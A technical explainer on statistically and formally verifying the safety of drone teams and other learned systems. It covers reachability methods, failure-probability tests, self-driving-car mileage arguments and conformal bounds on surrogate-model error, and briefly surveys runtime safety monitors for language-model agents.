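In a next-state surrogate, the errors of each step also carry over to the next. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° per step, and at each step the program turns its previous box and encloses the result in a new upright box. Every box is √2 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Zonotopes and stars avoid this error because they can turn with the square, but their errors from approximating ReLU still accumulate.

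### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set makes over-approximations smaller, because fewer neurons change sign within each piece. With two pieces in the example, intervals give [0, 1] for x from 0 to 1 and [0, 2] for x from 1 to 2. With four pieces, the highest computed value falls from 2 to 1.5. In general, the excess above the true maximum equals the width of a piece, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 200 pieces.

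The pieces don't depend on each other, so computers can process them in parallel. In their 2023 work on data-driven reachability, Hashemi and colleagues recommend splitting for both types of star because it reduces the computing time of exact stars and the excess size of approximate ones.

Splitting works best with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, and the tool ReluVal, which combines intervals with repeated splitting, settled all 45 cases in 416 seconds, faster than exact stars. But halving every range is impractical for the ten drones, which have 60 starting variables. Engineers would have to split only the few variables that matter most, such as the positions of the two drones closest to each other.

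Even a system with only two variables may have to be divided into many cells. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. They divided its possible positions and speeds into cells. If a cell was too large, the set computed for the car's state one step later overlapped the cell itself, so the analysis couldn't rule out that the car stayed there forever. They kept dividing such cells until none overlapped in this way, which left 341,523 cells. This proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state.

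Testing 100 random points in each cell to find the controller's possible actions missed only one action in one cell, which ReluVal found. A single missing action is enough to invalidate a proof about all states.

### Sets estimated from samples alone

Other methods skip the surrogate and estimate the reachable set directly from sampled runs. One of them uses Christoffel functions, which are small where samples are dense and grow with distance from them. (Strictly, this describes the inverse of the Christoffel function.) To compute one, engineers collect all products of the state variables up to some degree q in a vector v(x). They average the matrix v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the samples to get M, and calculate

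v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x).

The estimated set contains every state where this number is below a threshold. With one variable and q = 1, the number is 1 + (x − mean)²/variance, so the set is an interval around the sample mean. Higher degrees allow more complicated shapes.

The method needs independent samples from a fixed distribution but no equations of motion. It gives a probabilistic bound on how much of the true reachable set the estimate contains. Unlike an over-approximation, the estimate can miss reachable states, though these may be rare.

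Hashemi and colleagues (2024) point out that the method has to invert the matrix, which grows quickly with the number of variables. For m variables, the matrix has (m + q choose q) rows, so the ten drones' 60 variables give 1,891 rows for q = 2 and 635,376 for q = 4.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses a program called GoTube, which estimates reachable sets from sampled runs. The starting states form a ball, and GoTube follows the run from its centre. It samples other starting states and measures how far their runs get from the central one at each time. It then uses estimated Lipschitz constants to work out how large a region around it each sampled state can account for. It keeps sampling until these regions cover enough of the ball's surface.

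GoTube sets the tube's radius to the largest sampled distance times a safety factor, such as 1.1. With confidence 1 − α, this radius is at least as large as the true largest distance over all starts, including those never sampled. GoTube's guarantee therefore covers all states, with probability α of being wrong, while the Christoffel method's guarantee covers most states.

Samples can cover all starts only because nearby starts have similar runs. The two drones that meet head-on would be hard to cover this way because starts a millimetre apart can lead to positions 2 m apart, so the region around each sample would have to be tiny near the centre line.

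Lemmel and colleagues set α to 0.2, and the bound applies to each time step separately. This may be good enough for their purpose, deciding when a more skilled human or program should take over from a controller in training, but it would be far too weak to certify a drone team. They note that these tubes can handle more variables than grid-based methods such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

### Discrete states and the probability of reaching them

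Engineers can also describe a system by a few discrete states, such as the phases of a task. A Markov chain gives the probability of each transition between these states, assuming that it depends only on the current state. If engineers estimate these probabilities by counting transitions in logs, the chain is a surrogate fitted to sampled runs, like the neural networks above.

The useful quantity is the probability that the chain ever reaches an unsafe state. Checking only whether it can reach one is usually pointless, because the answer is yes if the logs contain even one transition into an unsafe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for language-model agents, describes the general technique as probabilistic model checking.

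Suppose a team of delivery robots has four states:

- From Normal, it goes to Done with probability 0.9 and to Conflict with 0.1.
- From Conflict, it goes to Normal with probability 0.6, to Done with 0.3 and to Unsafe with 0.1.

Done and Unsafe end the run. Let p be the probability of ever reaching Unsafe from Normal, and c the same probability from Conflict. Then

p = 0.1c and c = 0.6p + 0.1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = 0.06c + 0.1, so c = 0.1/0.94 = 10.6% and p = 1.06%. If the true probability of the last transition is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and that of Done is 0.2 instead of 0.3, p doubles to 2.13%. So p depends heavily on one of the rarest transitions, for which the logs contain the least data.

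Thirty logged runs would include only about three visits to Conflict. With probability 73%, none of the 30 runs would reach Unsafe, and simple counting would then estimate p as zero. A common remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds one to the count of every transition considered possible. Suppose the 30 runs contain three conflicts, of which two return to Normal and one goes to Done. Smoothing raises the estimate of p from zero to 2.1%, but the increase comes entirely from the added counts.

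If every log starts in Normal and continues to the end, a chain estimated by counting gives exactly the same risk for a whole run as a simple tally of the share of logged runs that were unsafe. The chain's advantage is that it also gives the risk from states in the middle of a run, and engineers can recalculate the risk after changing one transition.

These mid-run estimates assume that a run's history doesn't affect its risk from the current state. Suppose the first conflict in a run becomes unsafe 8% of the time, but any later conflict does so 40% of the time and otherwise returns to Normal. Most logged conflicts are first ones, so the average is about 10%. The chain gives a risk of about 11% for every conflict, although the true risk from a second one is 43%. Engineers could fix this by making "second conflict" a separate state, but they would first have to know that the risks differ.

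### Markov chains for language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied this approach to agents in which a language model chooses actions such as using a software tool or moving a household robot. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Pro2Guard* (2025), uses a learned Markov chain to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens.

To use ProbGuard, experts choose yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate how likely each transition between states is, and calculates the probability of remaining safe given the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

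Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. With warnings instead of stops at the same threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. Warnings seem better for most household tasks, but not for tasks where an accident could be fatal.

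ProbGuard was also tested on a driving system without a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of a collision up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe test scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead.

ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee, but the tests didn't meet its conditions. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or driving scenario. They calculate that getting within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks, and between 185 and 1,016 for driving under a weaker form of the guarantee. An error of ten points would still be too large to check a limit of 1%. They also note that the guarantee covers errors from having too few samples but not from poorly chosen states. The results therefore support using ProbGuard as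 a warning system, but not as a source of reliable failure probabilities.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a Markov decision process and updates it while the agent is working. This kind of model separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. For example, an agent can choose to run a set of software tests, but whether they pass is uncertain. A model checker can then calculate the worst case, which is the highest probability of an unsafe outcome over all possible choices.

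Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard by estimating how likely RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, is to make a successful repair and how many steps it needs. This proof of concept doesn't measure whether the monitoring makes agents safer, and developers have to define the states by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) automates part of this work by having a language model help choose the states before an algorithm learns the transitions.

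AgentGuard's model describes one agent. For teams, Koohestani suggests stochastic games, in which several agents make choices that affect the same uncertain outcomes.

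## Testing the hypothesis that unsafe runs are rare

A hypothesis test needs only runs of the team or its simulator, without equations or a surrogate. Engineers execute n runs, count the unsafe ones and decide whether p, the true probability of an unsafe run, is below the tolerated limit ε. The result applies only to the system that produced the runs, so a test in a simulator does not certify the real drones.

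The null hypothesis is that the team is not safe enough, or p ≥ ε. Engineers reject it only if the runs they observed would be very unlikely under it. They may still certify an unsafe team, with probability at most α, or refuse to certify a safe one, with probability β. The second error costs money and delays a useful product.

A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is keeping a false one. Which mistake counts as type I therefore depends on which claim is the null hypothesis. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) take as their null hypothesis that self-driving cars are no safer than human drivers, so their type I error is approving cars that are no safer. In *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) take as theirs that the system meets its requirement, so their type I error is rejecting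 a system that does. Anyone comparing α, the allowed type I error rate, between two papers must first check which null hypothesis each one uses.

### Counting clean runs

In the simplest test, engineers certify the team only if all n runs are safe. If the runs are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an unsafe team, p is at least ε, so the probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Engineers therefore choose n so that

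(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

| Tolerated limit ε | Clean runs for α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

At α = 5%, n is roughly 3/ε, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many runs. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer runs, since reducing α from 5% to 0.1% only multiplies n by 2.3. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that confidence, ε = 1% would take 69 clean runs.

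The required number of clean runs doesn't depend on the number of drones, state variables or time steps, because each run counts only as safe or unsafe. A team of 1,000 drones needs 299 clean runs, the same as a team of ten. A larger team is still harder to certify, since its runs take longer to simulate and it has more ways to fail. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, compared with 45 for ten drones, so each pair's probability of failure has to be roughly 110 times lower for the team to have the same p. Adding an eleventh drone to a certified team of ten creates a new system, so engineers must start counting clean runs again.

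A confidence level of 95% doesn't mean that a certified team is safe with probability 95%. Suppose a company tests 100 team designs, of which 90 have p = 1% and ten never fail. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 unsafe designs pass 299 runs without a failure, and all ten safe ones do, so about 31% of the certified designs are unsafe.

### Allowing for some unsafe runs

The zero-failure test rejects many good teams. A team with p = 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one unsafe run in 299 runs.

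The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, makes use of tests in which some runs fail. If k of n runs are unsafe, the upper bound on p is the value u for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer unsafe runs if p were equal to u. That result would be even less likely for any p above u, so engineers can rule those values out and be wrong with probability at most α. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α, as in the zero-failure test. One unsafe run in 299 gives a bound of 1.6%. Three in 1,000 give a bound of 0.77%, which meets a limit of 1% but not one of 0.5%.

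Engineers can plan a test that allows a few failures by adding runs. To show that p is below 1% with α = 5%, they need 299 runs with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. A system with p = 0.1% passes the 628-run test 97% of the time, but the 299-run test only 74% of the time.

### Deciding while the runs come in

With the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed, engineers update the evidence after every run and stop once it is strong enough. They compare two particular values of p, such as p₀ = 1% for an unsafe team and p₁ = 0.1% for a safe one. After n runs, k of them unsafe, the likelihood ratio is

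Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Λ is how many times more probable the observed runs are if p is 0.1% than if it is 1%. Engineers certify the team when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, reject it when Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise observe more runs. If the error rates α and β are both set at 5%, these thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

Each clean run multiplies Λ by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so a team with no unsafe runs passes after 326 runs. An unsafe run multiplies Λ by 0.1, which takes about 254 more clean runs to offset. Two unsafe runs among the first 185 are enough to reject the team. If p is 0.1%, the test takes about 400 runs on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits takes 628.

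Why can engineers look at the result after every run without spoiling it? Suppose p is exactly 1%. The average factor by which the next run multiplies Λ is then

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) = 0.001 + 0.999 = 1.

Λ starts at 1, so its average stays at 1 if engineers stop as soon as it reaches 20. If it had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of wrongly certifying the team at or below 5%, however long the testing continues. Wald's threshold of 19 is an approximation that can let this chance slightly exceed 5%, and using 20 instead requires six more clean runs.

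Neither error limit applies if p lies between 0.1% and 1%. This range is the indifference region, where engineers have decided in advance to accept either result. The test needs such a region because distinguishing p = 1% from p = 0.9999% would take an enormous number of runs. Engineers can narrow the region, but the test then needs more runs. If they raise the lower bound from 0.1% to 0.5%, certifying the team takes at least 585 runs instead of 326. If they raise it to 0.9%, even a fixed-size test takes about 100,000 runs.

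### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies tests like these to requirements written in a formal logic. These requirements can cover more than collisions. For the ten drones, the requirement might be that no two drones ever come within 1 m of each other and that every drone reaches its target by step 50.

This suits teams because the test includes any danger that appears only when all the drones fly together, even if nobody foresaw it. Qin and colleagues note that the method assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs, only that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, but they use conformal inference instead of counting unsafe runs.

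*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems* (Ghosh and André, 2025) uses a Bayesian zero-failure test to investigate past operations from incomplete logs. The program simulates random runs, discards those that don't match the log, and checks the rest until it finds an unsafe run or has enough clean ones. The test treats all values of p as equally likely beforehand and requires evidence of 100,000 to 1 that p is below 1%, which takes 1,146 clean runs. In the ordinary zero-failure test, that many runs would correspond to an α of about 0.001%.

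Finding matching runs can take most of the effort. In a jet engine model, 31% of simulated runs matched a log that covered about 3% of the time steps, and the analysis took 17 seconds. When the log covered 11%, only 2.7% of runs matched and the analysis took 226 seconds. All three case studies were of single systems, so they don't show how the method would perform on a team, where each run would have to match the logs of many agents at once.

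Estimating a quantity precisely can take far more runs than checking it against a limit. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami (2022) estimated the average distance between the water level in a simulated pumping system and its target. They needed about 60,600 simulations and six hours to get within 2% of the true value with 98% confidence.

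They then trained a surrogate on 1,000 simulations, used about 4,500 more to estimate its average error, and ran the rest of the analysis on the surrogate. This took 32 minutes and gave almost the same estimate, 0.148 instead of 0.147. The saving may not carry over to rare unsafe runs, since the surrogate's average error can be small even when its errors on those runs are large.

### How testers certify unsafe teams

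The error limits hold only if engineers choose the rules before the first run and then follow them. A common mistake is to extend a test that went badly. Suppose engineers plan 299 runs, see one failure, and continue to 473 because a test of that length allows one failure. A team with p = 1% has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and the option to extend raises that to 7.6%. A second extension to 628 runs, after a second failure, raises it to 9.3%, and with no limit on extensions the team eventually passes.

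Stopping early because the results look good causes the same problem. Engineers who want to check results along the way should use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. Otherwise, they should write down the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before testing starts.

Another mistake is to repeat the whole test after each repair. Suppose p = 1% and the repairs don't help. The system then has a 5% chance of passing each new set of 299 runs, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. By the union bound, engineers can keep the total chance to at most 5% by allowing 0.5% for each of the ten attempts, which raises the number of clean runs required per attempt from 299 to 528.

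If they don't know how many attempts they will need, they can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving the figure each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt takes 368 clean runs, and each later one takes about 69 more than the one before.

Every attempt also needs new runs. If engineers repair the controller and replay the same 299 starting states and gusts, they can check whether the known failures are fixed, but they can't tell how often the repaired team fails in general, because they designed the repair with those runs in mind.

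Changing the software during a test is just as bad. If engineers update the controllers after 150 clean runs and then add 149 clean runs with the new version, only the last 149 count for the version they will deploy. Those runs show only that p is below 2%, rather than below 1%. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software during the test and starting again after any change that could affect behaviour.

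This is hard to reconcile with how companies develop learned components. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement. A team that gets new networks every week may never complete 29,956 runs on one version.

Runs that aren't independent can distort the test result the most. Suppose wind makes 20% of crossings unsafe on one day in 20, and no crossing is unsafe on other days, so p is 1% overall. If engineers fly all 299 runs within ten days, they have a 60% chance of avoiding the wind, so the system passes at least 60% of the time. If they fly one run a day for 299 days, it passes only 5% of the time. In a simulator, they can draw new weather for every run. Outdoors, they can treat each day as a single sample and test the share of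 days with an unsafe run.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. With each mile as one trial, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The formula is only approximate here, since two deaths in one crash aren't independent.

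Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes more driving. If their true death rate is 20% lower, a test with α = 5% needs about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. If the rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles. Tests on more common events need far fewer miles. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

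Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but at least one fatal crash occurred during those miles. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one has to count too.

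Even if that death was the only one, the binomial bound for Waymo's miles would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.09. Waymo considers its miles too few to test deaths separately.

Serious crashes are frequent enough to test whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. At the rate of human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, but they were in about three. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of up to 7.8 over that distance, 87% below the human figure. The test took far fewer miles than the billions in Kalra and Paddock because serious injuries are more common than deaths and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than a 20% reduction.

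Independent evidence supports a lower crash rate, although for a broader category of crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. Leaving out freeways matters because Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Waymo also combines the miles driven on many software releases because each release alone would have too little data. The figures are therefore strong evidence about the fleet's average record on city streets, but they aren't enough to certify the latest release. Waymo uses a separate process to approve each release before it goes out.

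If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, it may soon be feasible to test their death rate. A test that allows up to two deaths would take about 578 million miles to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate were 80% lower than that, the fleet would pass 87% of the time. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need about 26 years to drive that far, but Waymo's cars already cover millions of miles a week.

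### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Engineers draw runs from a distribution D′ instead of D and give each run θ the weight w(θ) = D(θ)/D′(θ), the ratio of its likelihood in reality to its likelihood in the test. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of all unsafe runs, divided by n.

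Suppose strong gusts hit one drone run in 1,000 and make 10% of those runs unsafe, while calm runs are always safe. Then p is 0.01%, so ordinary sampling produces one unsafe run in 10,000 on average. If engineers put gusts in half of the simulated runs, each gusty run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, they can expect about 50 unsafe ones, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%. The typical error is about 14% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need over 500,000 runs to be as precise.

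However, engineers have to know which conditions are dangerous, for instance from an earlier search for failures. Suppose 0.02% of calm runs are also unsafe because of a fault that nobody knows about. The true p is then 0.03%. With only 500 calm runs in the test, there is a 90% chance that none of them shows the fault, and the estimate stays near 0.01%. The calculated error also stays small, because all the unsafe runs in the sample have the same low weight. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping a large share of ordinary runs in D′, and they should never give zero probability to conditions that can occur in reality.

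## Bounding a surrogate's error with conformal inference

Engineers who analyse a surrogate instead of counting unsafe runs can use conformal inference to get the bound they need on the surrogate's error. They collect n calibration runs that are not used in training and compute one score per run, such as the difference between the predicted and actual safety margins. They choose one of these n scores as a threshold q, so that a new run's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε.

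### The rank of a new score

Suppose the errors in nine calibration runs are 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 21 and 40 cm. If a tenth run comes from the same process, the chance that its error exceeds 40 cm is one in ten, because each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the largest error. This holds for any shape of error distribution.

The argument works only if the ten scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in any order. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, but runs can also be exchangeable without being independent. For example, if engineers shuffle a log of 1,000 recorded runs and draw 100 of them, no run can come up twice, so the draws depend on each other, but every order is still equally likely.

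The general proof takes three steps. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the calibration scores and R the new one, and assume there are no ties.

1. Because the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, R is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest calibration score. Then R ≤ q exactly when the rank of R is at most k.
3. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

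Ties can only raise this probability. For the nine runs and ε = 20%, k is 8 and the threshold is 21 cm.

If k is greater than n, no calibration score is large enough, so the only valid threshold is infinity. Lindemann and colleagues conclude that a useful calibration set needs n to be at least (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 runs for ε = 1%. They tested the result on simulated position sensors with a target of 95%, drawing a new calibration set and one new measurement in each of 500 trials. The measurement stayed within the threshold in 96.3% of trials with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The sampling error with 500 trials is about one percentage point, so all three figures are consistent with the theory.

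The proof holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate. Suppose a surrogate predicts that all ten drones stay where they started. If they fly 30 m, the errors are around 30 m, and so is the threshold. The bound is correct but useless for verification, because it can't rule out a collision between any two drones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the same point about prediction in general. A poor model leads to a large prediction set, possibly an infinite one, but the set still contains the true value as often as guaranteed.

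Some researchers call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. The score doesn't have to be a residual. In *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026), the surrogate predicts a zonotope, and the score is the smallest amount the zonotope must grow to contain the actual output. Researchers have also used conformal inference to set the threshold of a Christoffel function. According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, this approach needs fewer samples and copes better with outliers.

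### One calibration set or the average over many

The proof gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new run. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that engineers would need fresh calibration data for every new run to rely on this guarantee. In practice, they use the same calibration set for every flight.

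Let the coverage C be the probability that a new run's score is at most q, given the calibration set that engineers drew, so C varies from one set to another. Let F(r) be the probability that a run's score is at most r. If F is continuous, the values F(R₁), …, F(Rₙ) are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. C is the k-th smallest of these n values, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same number as in the marginal guarantee.

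With n = 99 and ε = 1%, the threshold is the largest score and C follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution. C is below some value c only if all 99 evenly spread values are, so

Pr[C < c] = c⁹⁹.

The mean of C is exactly 99%, as guaranteed. But C is below 99% with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. In about 5% of calibration sets it is below 97%, so more than three runs in 100 exceed the threshold.

Rare encounters can cause such a shortfall. If 2% of runs contain a head-on encounter, the probability that none of the 99 calibration runs contains one is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. In that case, with errors of 1 m in head-on encounters and 5 cm elsewhere, as before, the threshold is 5 cm, and the error in 2% of new runs exceeds it by 95 cm.

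A calibration-conditional guarantee limits how often engineers get an unlucky set:

Pr[C ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over the calibration set, and C already includes the probability over the new run. The definition of a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate requires this version because the definition concerns one fixed δ rather than an average over many.

If the threshold is the largest calibration score, C is below 1 − ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below 5% for ε = 1% requires at least 299 calibration runs, the same number that the test with no failures requires.

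### Why the numbers match those of a binomial test

The two calculations match because both give the probability that n runs include none of a kind that occurs 1% of the time. Let r* be the error that exactly 1% of runs exceed, and call a run bad if its error is above r*. The largest calibration score is too low only if the calibration set contains no bad run. Likewise, a team with a failure probability of exactly 1% passes the zero-failure test only if no test run is unsafe. The probability in both cases is 0.99ⁿ.

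The match extends to other thresholds. The k-th smallest score is too low only if at most n − k calibration runs are bad. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that the calibration-conditional guarantee holds if

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻ᵏ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α.

This is the formula for a test that allows n − k failures. At ε = 1% and α = 5%, engineers can therefore use the second-largest score as the threshold with 473 runs, and the third-largest with 628. With 10,000 runs, they can disregard the 83 largest scores, so a single outlier no longer determines the threshold.

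Simpler formulas can require many more runs. Lindemann and colleagues replace 1 − ε in the calculation of k with 1 − ε + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). For ε = 1% and α = 5%, this doesn't give a finite threshold until n is about 15,000 runs. Their other formula, meant for small ε, needs about 1,700. A computer can easily evaluate the binomial sum, so there is little reason to use either formula at such a small ε.

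*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses hypothesis tests directly. For each candidate threshold, its algorithm counts the calibration scores above that threshold and tests whether the true share of runs with such scores could still exceed the limit.

Even 10,000 calibration runs may be too few when ε is very small. With ε = 0.01%, the standard deviation of C is then about as large as ε itself. Hashemi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 10,000 runs give tight guarantees for any ε, because the standard deviation is at most half a percentage point. In one experiment with ε = 0.01%, they used 20,000 calibration runs, which makes the threshold the second-largest score. About 41% of calibration sets of that size give coverage below 99.99%. Theirs was apparently adequate, because the measured coverage in 300,000 further runs was 99.99%.

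Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against using a conformal guarantee as an estimate of the failure probability. Suppose engineers use no surrogate and score each run by its negated safety margin, so that a positive score means an unsafe run. If all 299 runs are safe, the largest score is negative, and engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of new runs are safe. If one of the 299 is unsafe, the largest score is positive. Engineers can then conclude, with the same confidence, that at least 99% of new runs are no worse than that unsafe run, but they can't tell from this how many new runs are safe.

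Engineers have to choose k and ε before they see the scores, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds if they switch to the second-largest score at this point. Coppola and Mazo found this mistake in published work on safety verification and recommend binomial bounds for such questions. The Clopper-Pearson bound, for example, is valid for any number of failures because the designers fixed the 1 m rule in advance.

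### Covering 3,000 errors at once

A surrogate for a whole run of the ten drones predicts 3,000 numbers, and all 3,000 errors have to stay within their bounds in the same run. Hashemi and colleagues (2023) calculated a separate threshold for each number and combined them with a union bound. For a total failure probability of 1%, each threshold may then fail with probability 1%/3,000, or one in 300,000. A threshold with failure probability ε needs at least (1 − ε)/ε calibration runs, which here is 299,999. The formula in the 2023 paper gives 599,999, about twice as many as necessary.

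Collecting more runs doesn't make this approach much less conservative, because the union bound is exact only if no two errors exceed their thresholds in the same run. A drone that is off course at step 20 is usually still off course at step 21, so the same few runs tend to account for most of the large errors. With thousands of separate thresholds, the bound counts each of these runs once for every threshold it exceeds, which makes the thresholds larger than they need to be.

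The alternative is to score each run by its largest weighted residual R, which the quantile loss already uses. R is at most q exactly when every error Rʲ is at most q/αⱼ, where αⱼ is that error's weight. One threshold on R therefore bounds all 3,000 errors without a union bound. The marginal guarantee requires 99 calibration runs, and a guarantee with 95% confidence requires 299. The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the guarantee relies only on ranking whole runs by their scores.

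For a single quadcopter with 1,200 predicted numbers and ε = 0.01%, Hashemi and colleagues compared the calibration runs required by two methods: 24 million for the union bound and 10,000 for the largest residual. The 24 million comes from their earlier formula, but the exact minimum for the union bound is about 12 million. Using the largest residual therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1,200 rather than 2,400.

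Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured how conservative the union bound is. They predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 time steps and aimed to keep the whole path within its bounds in 95% of cases. Coverage was 99.5% with the union bound and 95.6% with the largest weighted residual. For the altitude of an F-16 over 25 steps, the figures were 99.3% and 95.3%. The union bound's extra coverage comes from wider regions around each prediction, which a robot then has to avoid. Switching to the largest weighted residual shrank the regions more for the pedestrians than for the F-16, probably because the pedestrian prediction errors had longer tails.

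### Choosing the weights

The guarantee holds for any positive weights, but bad weights make some bounds much too wide. Suppose the surrogate's position error is typically 1 cm at step 1 and 50 cm at step 50. With equal weights, the last steps determine the score, so a threshold of 65 cm also applies to step 1. Setting each weight to one divided by the typical error at that step makes the typical weighted error 1 at every step. A threshold of 1.3 then gives bounds of 1.3 cm at step 1 and 65 cm at step 50.

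Engineers can estimate such weights from the training runs, for instance by dividing each error by the largest one seen in training. Cleaveland and colleagues instead use a separate set of runs to find the weights that minimise the (1 − ε)-quantile of the score. They require the weights to add up to one, which rules out setting them all to zero. The exact problem contains yes-or-no variables that record which step has the largest error in each run. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that dropping these variables leaves the optimal value unchanged, which makes the problem easier to solve for long runs. Ma and colleagues use the same method for their error intervals.

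In their 2024 work, Hashemi and colleagues trained the weights together with the surrogate, then tightened the bounds using another set of runs. For each predicted number, they calculated Rʲ/R in every run and took the largest value as the new 1/αⱼ. This step never widens a bound, and it leaves the score of every run in that set unchanged. For example, if a velocity error never exceeded 0.2 times the score, a bound of 0.5 times the threshold was wider than necessary.

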